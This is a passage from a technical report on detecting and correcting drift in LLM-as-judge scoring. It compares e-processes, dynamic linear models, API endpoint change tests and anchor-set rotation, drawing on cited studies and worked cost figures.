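Pairing cuts the detection delay by more than half for a small jump, but makes little difference for a large one because the cap on the bets limits how quickly the process can detect it. With fifty anchors a week, the paired process would still take three or four weeks to detect the 19-point fall. The Bayes-factor monitor, with its noise variance set for fixed anchors, would on average pass its threshold in the first week, but it would raise a false alarm about once every 40 weeks.

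Li's stored scores cannot show how well pairing works, because in that simulation an unchanged judge always gives the same answer the same score. The first anchor to get a different score would therefore prove that the judge had changed. The lenient model changed the helpfulness score of 36% of answers, so a paired detector would need only about three re-scorings to detect the change. A fair test needs several real runs of each judge version.

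### What a dynamic linear model would add

An e-process alarm shows that the judge has changed, on which rubric and in which direction, but not by how much. Wealth of 100 can come from a large shift over a few anchors or a small one over many. The team also needs the size of the shift, any change in slope, the uncertainty of these estimates and a way to correct its live scores. A dynamic linear model provides all four, but its false-alarm rate is not guaranteed when its assumptions fail.

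To catch a change that does not affect the average gap, a team could run another e-process on the gap multiplied by the anchor's centred human label, as in the cusum for slope changes. This product also has fixed limits.

Zhang and Yang propose a different follow-up to a version change, a one-off audit that uses about 200 anchor calls to answer three questions in order.

1. Has the judge stopped distinguishing between items? If more than half of the scores have the same value, or sound and flawed proposals get nearly the same scores, the team should not use the new judge.
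2. Has the ranking of items changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version? If so, the team should re-score old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.
3. Do more than 10% of items now fall on the other side of the pass mark? If so, the team should recalibrate.

Answering the second question requires a record of how much an unchanged judge varies. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between two runs of the same version was 0.68 to 0.82 for most judges, but only 0.34 for the older Mistral model. Agreement between versions was lower, at 0.61 for Qwen, 0.51 for Gemma and 0.18 for Mistral.

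Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two new pairs of models. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the audit recommended recalibration. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions disagreed on 33% of pass decisions, and calibration on the anchors reduced this to 19%. A dynamic linear model could flag a slope near zero, but it would need item effects to detect a change in ranking, because such a change can leave the calibration line unchanged.

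### Using the two together

The simplest combination uses the e-process to detect changes and the filter to estimate the calibration line. Until the e-process raises an alarm, the filter runs with a small step variance, because the judge is probably stable. After an alarm, the team raises the step variance and has the judge score the whole anchor set again. The team needs fresh scores because the readings that trigger an alarm tend to exaggerate the change.

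The new line can also help with the case that Li's rule leaves open, where the product may have gotten worse at the same time as the judge changed. The team can convert live scores from before the change to the human scale with the old line, convert those from after it with the new line, and compare the two. The uncertainty in both lines limits how small a decline this comparison can reveal.

After each confirmed change, the e-process must restart with a new baseline. The 10% limit on the chance of a false alarm then applies separately to each stretch between restarts, so the chance of at least one false alarm over several years is higher.

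A closer combination uses the filter's forecasts to set the bets. The guarantee holds for any bet within the cap that depends only on past scores, as the filter's forecasts do. A good bet is roughly the forecast shift divided by the sum of its square and the noise variance. If the filter estimates that scores have fallen by 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.16, the bet is 0.02/(0.0004 + 0.0256), or 0.77, on the original scale of the gap, where the cap is about 1. Because the filter gives less weight to old readings, a long quiet period would no longer keep the bets small.

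If the filter's assumptions are wrong, the bets will be poor and the alarm will be slow, but the limit on false alarms will still hold. This approach seems the most promising use of a dynamic linear model as a detector, though nobody appears to have tried it on an LLM judge.

### Dating a change without human labels

Other methods test only whether an API still serves the same model, without considering grades. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of responses to the same prompts, for example from one API at two different times. The test measures whether responses match, character by character or token by token, less often between the samples than within them. With about ten responses to each of 20 to 25 prompts, it detected changes such as reduced numerical precision with a median power of 77.4%. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama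 models differed from the weights Meta had released.

Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. On a benchmark of small modifications to open-weight models, Chauvin and colleagues measured the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.915 for their method, which tracks token probabilities, and 0.670 for the earlier test by Gao and colleagues. Hourly checks with the earlier test would cost $146 a year, about a thousand times as much as with the newer method.

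But most endpoints do not return token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without them by searching for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's reply. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change to the model is enough to break the tie, so one of the words stops appearing. The method reached 0.9 on a similar benchmark and cost $2.20 a year.

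The researchers found suitable prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. But each prompt works only for the model it was found on, so a team has to search again after each change. The method also requires a temperature setting, which some providers no longer offer.

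*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining such tests with an e-process. Its monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours, compares the responses with a baseline and accumulates the evidence with e-values. After an alarm, the latest responses become the new baseline. In controlled tests, the monitor detected changes of model family, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

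In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 raised an alarm. Such constant alarms do not help date an update. Like Li's process, the monitor compares everything with one noisy baseline, so an unusual baseline could produce repeated false evidence of change.

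If a team runs an open-weight judge through a provider, it can also compare the provider's responses with those of its own copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes such a test. The test needs full access to a reference model, so it cannot be used with closed judges.

Many endpoint changes may not affect grading, so a team that gets an alarm from one of these tests should first re-score its whole anchor set, and raise the filter's step variance only if the scores have changed. Chauvin and colleagues likewise suggest using their cheap test to trigger fuller investigations.

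Endpoint tests cannot replace the anchors. They send their own prompts, so they would miss an edit to the team's scoring prompt, such as the stricter one in Li's trial. Even when they detect a change, they do not show whether the judge has become harsher.

### The missing comparison

The closest published comparison is by Subasic and colleagues, who tested 17 calibration methods on five datasets. The methods included a linear regression and a Bayesian estimate that update with each labelled example. But every judge stayed the same throughout, so methods that never discount old data were at no disadvantage.

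A proper trial would run a dynamic linear model and competing methods on the same anchor scores, with the dates of the changes withheld. Sunkavalli's released collection of 110,571 judge calls is a good place to start, but its three runs of each version are too few for a long series because a simulation would soon have to reuse them.

Researchers could collect fresh data by scoring 100 anchors fifty times with each of ten judge versions. This would take 50,000 calls and cost only about $200 at the average price Sunkavalli paid. They should spread the runs over different times of day and several weeks, so that the data include any errors that all the anchors share. They would need judge versions that are still available, or open-weight ones.

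The streams should cover these situations:

- an unchanged judge, for the equivalent of several years
- sudden shifts of about 20, 50 and 130 points, after both short and long quiet periods
- a change in slope that leaves the average gap alone
- a new version that gives almost every item the same score
- slow drift, which researchers could imitate by drawing a growing share of scores from the new version
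- one faulty batch, followed by a return to normal.

Trials should include the dynamic linear model with and without item effects, online changepoint detection, Li's e-process, the paired version, and a process whose bets come from the filter. Comparison with a calibration line fitted separately to each batch would show whether tracking over time improves the estimates.

Each method should get the same number of judge calls. The researchers should set each method's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on one set of streams, then measure performance on another. With about 1,000 streams per condition, they could estimate a false-alarm rate near 10% to within about 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 points for 60 streams.

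The trial should record, as well as detection delay, how far the estimated offset and slope are from the truth one, four and twelve batches after a change, how often the 95% intervals contain the true values, and how closely the corrected scores match human scores on new items. The dynamic linear model could raise more false alarms than the e-process and still be worth running if its estimates after a change are more accurate than those from a line fitted to the latest batch.

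## Time series from deployed systems and human raters

The closest field use of these methods appears to be in *Reliability of AI Agents*, where Zhang and Esposito (2026) fitted a local-level model to human reviewers' scores for an AI agent called Zara. Zara conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart, and scored each on a checklist that included slow replies, interruptions and frozen video.

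This model tracks the agent, using ratings from people. Every batch contains new interviews and the model assumes that the graders stay the same, whereas anchor monitoring keeps the items fixed to detect changes in the grader. The study therefore provides evidence about how a local-level model performs on a short series from a working system, but not about how LLM judges drift.

### Separating the agent from its reviewers

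Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. Zhang and Esposito treat each score as the sum of the agent's level in that batch, the reviewer's severity, and noise, and estimate these in two stages.

1. **Regression.** Every batch and every reviewer gets its own coefficient. A and B scored interviews from the same batches, so a change in the agent cannot explain the difference between them within a batch. The batch coefficients give the agent's level on A's scale, with no assumption about how it moves.
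2. **Local-level model.** The batch coefficients become noisy readings of a level that moves by Gaussian steps. The regression supplies the noise variances, so the only unknown is the weekly step variance, which Zhang and Esposito estimate by maximum likelihood. A smoother then gives the agent's path.

On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The gap was 1.40 for slow replies and 0.13 for the structure of the conversation, so no single correction would fit the whole checklist. B also flagged critical failures less often than A.

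Reviewer B's arrival hid the agent's improvement in the raw scores. From 9 May to 10 August, the adjusted level rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because the change of reviewers lowered it by 0.34. Over the whole period, the smoothed, adjusted level rose by 0.53 standard deviations, while the raw trend was flat, at 0.002 standard deviations per month. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, also rose steadily.

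The regression accounted for nearly all of this result. A reading from an average-sized batch, about 200 interviews, has a standard deviation of about 0.063. With the estimated step variance, the local-level model has a gain of about 0.78, so its estimate depends mostly on the newest batch, and the standard deviation falls only to about 0.056. The model is more useful for estimating how fast the agent's level moves.

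### A few steps or steady drift

Zhang and Esposito estimated the step variance three times. In two of them, they let the level jump freely on certain dates, so movement on those dates did not count towards the variance. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the index.

| Dates when the level could jump freely | Typical weekly step | 95% interval | Test of zero drift |
|---|---|---|---|
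| None | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 | p < 0.001 |
| Three software releases | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 | p < 0.001 |
| Three releases and late May | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.151 | p = 0.50 |

The estimate rose slightly in the second row, whereas it would have fallen if the firm's own releases had caused most of the movement. The largest single shift, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the previous release. Once the model also allowed a jump between those batches, no sign of drift remained.

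That last result is weaker than it looks. Zhang and Esposito chose the late-May dates because they had seen a large movement there, and removing the largest movement from any series lowers its estimated variance. They also had only eight of the thirteen transitions between batches left for estimating that variance.

The records are not enough to determine what caused the late-May shift. Someone at the firm may have made a change outside the code repository, the vendor may have updated the model under its fixed name, or the mix of candidates may have changed.

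The share of interviews with a critical failure, by contrast, climbed from 2.8% to 6.3% by early May and then declined to 2.5%. Its typical weekly step was 0.93 percentage points. With jumps allowed at all the same dates, the step fell to 0.67 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Gaussian steps may therefore suit one measure of a system but not another.

### How long a reading stays informative

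A step variance also gives an estimate of how quickly an old reading loses its value. Let *P* be the variance of the estimated level just after the last batch, and *q* the weekly step variance. After *s* weeks without a new batch, the variance has grown to *P* + *qs*. If *D* is the size of change that the firm cares about, the uncertainty reaches that size when

*s* = (*D*² − *P*)/*q*.

Zhang and Esposito set *D* to 0.20, the change in the index around the April release. They took *q* from the second row of the table, 0.086², or about 0.0074, and their forecasts imply that *P* is about 0.003. The result is (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks. Across the 95% interval for the step size, the result ranges from 1 to 21 weeks.

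Even that wide range depends on drift being steady. The estimate of *q* in the table's third row is zero, which would mean a reading never expires, but at the upper end of that row's interval, a reading expires in less than two weeks.

If the level moves in steps, it makes more sense to estimate how often steps happen. The index had one large unexplained step in 19 weeks. At that rate, the chance of another within five weeks is about 23%. A five-week-old reading would be as accurate as a new one about three times in four, and badly wrong the rest of the time. A forecast standard deviation of 0.20 describes neither case. The rate is also very uncertain, because a single event is consistent with anything from one step every three or four weeks to fewer than one per decade.

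At the average rate of endpoint changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, a pinned LLM judge would have a 5% chance of changing within three weeks of the last reading and a 50% chance within 42 weeks.

Zhang and Esposito also derive the best interval between batches. When sampling noise is small compared with the drift between batches, it is

√(2*c*/(κ*q*)),

where *c* is the cost of a batch and κ converts uncertainty into a weekly loss. A batch that costs a quarter as much should therefore come twice as often. At the average price that Sunkavalli paid, scoring fifty anchors costs about 20 cents, so a team has little reason to let its readings of the judge get old. Human labels cost far more. The firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $13 per recording, including recordings from test versions of the agent. The useful life of a reading therefore matters most for the labels.

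### What other time-varying models add

Item response models, which test designers use to analyse exams, offer another way to track change. They give the probability that model *t* answers question *i* correctly as

1 / (1 + e^−*a*ᵢ(θₜ − *b*ᵢ)),

where θₜ is the model's ability, *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In a dynamic version, ability moves over time. Xu and Wu describe a study of this kind, *Longitudinal evaluation of large language models* (2026), which covered 18 GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and used one response per question from each.

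The method gives each model a single ability, so a rise in ability makes a correct answer more likely on every question. It therefore cannot represent an update that improves some answers and worsens others, which is the pattern Xu and Wu found in all nine of their comparisons. A dynamic linear model without item effects has a similar limitation. Its slope allows good and bad anchors to move in opposite directions, but two anchors with the same human label must move together.

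Comparing versions on one response per question can also miss real changes. When Xu and Wu drew one of their fifty responses at random for each version, the two versions gave the same result in 232 of the 457 cases where the success rate had changed. A team that wants to estimate a new judge's item effects should therefore score each anchor several times.

In *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing*, Yan, Tang and Shimada (2026) compared fixed and time-varying corrections to frozen models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. They used a Kalman smoother to estimate a separate correction for each question on the log-odds scale. The time-varying corrections moved by Gaussian steps.

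Tracking and the constant correction were both tested on four collections of student answers, with five prediction models each. The constant correction was better at ranking likely successes above likely failures in all 20 combinations, but its average advantage per collection was only 0.07 to 0.46 percentage points. In a simulation where difficulty did drift, tracking gained at most 0.7 percentage points over the constant correction, even with 300 answers per question.

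The reason is a shortage of data. If a question gets *n* right-or-wrong answers in each of two periods, the difference between the two estimated log-odds has a variance of at least 8/*n*. To be detectable at the 5% level, a change must exceed

1.96 × √(8/*n*).

In the collection with the strongest drift, a typical question had 4.8 answers per period. With that many answers, the threshold is 2.53, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 92% correct in one period. Yan and colleagues typically observed changes of 0.40, and even that figure includes noise. They estimate that tracking a drift of 0.05 per period would take around 100,000 answers per question.

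For a judge, the same bound suggests tracking changes shared across anchors. Fifty pass/fail anchors with independent noise could be enough to detect a shared change of 0.78, from a 50% pass rate to 69%. One anchor scored once per round could provide almost no information about its own movement, which supports keeping item effects constant until a new judge version arrives. The experiment is not evidence against tracking overall severity, because its main measure depends only on the order of the predictions, which a shift common to all questions doesn't change.

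In earlier work on tracking calibration in medicine, Davis and colleagues (2020) developed dynamic calibration curves for clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk. New patients' outcomes update the reference for these models, whereas an anchor's label doesn't change after raters assign it.

### Human standards also move

In the interview data, reviewer B was harsher than the other reviewer in all nine batches that both scored, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. A test rejected a constant gap (p = 0.015). After subtracting sampling error, the published figures imply that the true gap had a standard deviation of about 0.11. The agent itself typically moved by that amount in two weeks.

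If each reviewer's severity varied independently, this would add an error of about 0.05 to 0.08 to each batch, similar to the sampling error. The local-level model does not account for this error, so part of the agent's estimated drift may come from the reviewers.

A change that both reviewers shared would not show up in the gap and would look exactly like a change in the agent. Zhang and Esposito's one outside check on this was the number of support tickets about interviews, which fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The fall agrees with the direction of the improvement but can't confirm its size, because only some people who have a bad interview complain.

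Uto's model of human raters, described earlier, allows severity to change between periods. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) describes changes over a sequence of ratings. In this model, a rater's ability to separate good work from bad, which corresponds to the slope, can rise or fall smoothly as the rater learns or gets tired. The score for one case can also depend on the quality of the previous case, since raters may compare the two.

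Such effects can bias anchor labels when raters create them. A decent reply that follows an excellent one may get too low a label, and freezing the label preserves the error. Like other label errors, this distorts the estimated level but not the changes in it. Averaging labels from several raters who see the same items in different random orders reduces the error.

### When frozen labels go out of date

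Frozen labels can become outdated when the standard behind them changes. Suppose the shop's fifty anchors have an average frozen label of 4.0, and the judge gives them an average of 4.1. Managers now expect any reply about a refund to state when the money will arrive, and would give the same replies an average of 3.7.

Repairing the judge may then trigger an alarm, even if the repair brings its scores closer to what the managers want. If the team adds the new rule to the scoring prompt and the judge's average falls to 3.8, the judge is only 0.1 away from the managers' standard, but its gap to the frozen labels moves from +0.1 to −0.2.

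### When live items change and the anchors do not

Agreement with human scores can fall even if the judge and the human standard both stay the same. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested this with streams of 500 chatbot turns from online-shopping conversations. Human raters had scored the turns from 1 to 5, and the researchers arranged them so that the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. Software rewrote the judge's prompt at scheduled points, but not between items 163 and 265, so the model and prompt stayed the same for about fifty items on either side of the change.

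On streams that began with low-scoring turns, one GPT-5.4-nano judge's average error rose from 0.37 just before the change to 0.66 just after it. It was 0.69 after the next scheduled rewrite and 0.52 after the last one. Most of the other setups that Kleinkop and colleagues tested also recovered only partly.

The rewritten prompts had probably become too specialised for the earlier items. With the original prompt, the same model's error seems to have fallen from roughly 0.85 to 0.6 after the change, judging by the reported improvements. A new mix of items can therefore make an unchanged judge look better or worse.

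A judge's average error can change even when its calibration line does not. The compressed judge from the first section has a line with an offset of 1.7 and a slope of 0.5. For items with an average human label of 3, its scores average 3.2, which is 0.2 too high. If live items improve to an average label of 4, its scores average 3.7, which is 0.3 too low. Inverting the line still gives the correct average of 4, but subtracting the old gap of 0.2 gives 3.5.

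Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse the pass/fail version of this problem. They note that human-labelled sets usually stay fixed while the data under test keep changing. In one of their examples, the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Suppose 50% of a team's anchors are good, compared with 80% of its live answers. The table shows what different corrections would give with unlimited data.

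| Correction | Estimated share of good live answers |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Subtract the judge's average error on the anchors | 68% |
| Use the share of good anchors among those the judge passed and failed | 61% |
| Invert the judge's pass rates for good and bad anchors | 80% |

The uncorrected figure is close only because this judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel when about 75% of answers are good. The third correction is the pass/fail counterpart of the inverse regression, which predicts the human label from the judge's score. The last correction is the pass/fail counterpart of the classical method. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased when the share of good answers differed between the labelled set and the test data.

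It still assumes that the judge's error rates on good and bad answers are the same in both sets. That fails if customers start writing in Spanish and the judge is harsher on Spanish replies. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different groups, such as short and long answers, but each group then needs its own labelled items. In one of their examples, it took about 200 labelled items to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points, so four groups would need about 800 in total for the same precision in each.

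### Overlapping old and new anchors

A team can deal with ageing anchors by replacing a few at a time. At each changeover, it keeps most of the old anchors, adds new ones from recent traffic, and has the judge score both sets in the same week. Raters label the new anchors and re-label the old ones without seeing the earlier labels.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Likely cause of a difference |
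|---|---|---|
| Judge's earlier and current scores on old anchors | Items | The judge changed |
| Frozen and fresh labels on old anchors | Items | The human standard or the raters changed |
| Judge's current calibration lines on old and new anchors, with fresh labels | Judge, raters and date | The judge treats the new kind of item differently |

*Growing Pains* applies a similar idea to benchmarks for language models. It uses anchor questions to place new benchmarks on an existing scale, and holds the estimated properties of the older questions fixed so that results from different times are comparable. On collections based on the Open LLM Leaderboard and the MMLU exam questions, the method largely preserved the ranking of models at a lower cost than full evaluation. Because those questions have answer keys, the method does not have to handle raters whose standards change.

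A team can replace some of a judge's anchors with little loss of precision if it compares rounds on the anchors common to both. With fifty fixed anchors and the replication noise that Sunkavalli measured, the change between two rounds has a standard deviation of 8.7 points out of 1,000. If the team replaces ten anchors and compares the two rounds on the other forty, the standard deviation rises to 9.7. Replacing all fifty would raise it to about 32 points, because the new items and labels add their own errors.

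These errors accumulate. After five such changeovers, none of the original anchors may be left, and a comparison with the original judge depends on five links. With one scoring per round, the standard deviation of that comparison would be about 22 points. Ten scorings per round would reduce it to about 7 if the noise is independent.

Changes in the human standard are harder to measure. Suppose each label is the average of two raters and has an error of 0.5 points on the five-point scale. Re-labelling twenty old anchors would then measure a change with a standard error of 0.16, too imprecise to reliably detect the shop's shift of 0.3. Re-labelling all forty would reduce the standard error to 0.11. The original raters should do at least some of the re-labelling, because the severity of a new rater like reviewer B could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the standard.

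With ten new anchors and forty old ones, two raters would have to provide 100 labels at each changeover. These would cost about $1,300 at the interview firm's rate of $13 per label, although a chatbot reply should take less time to review than an interview. Ten rounds of judge scores on all sixty anchors, including the ten about to retire, would cost about $2.40.
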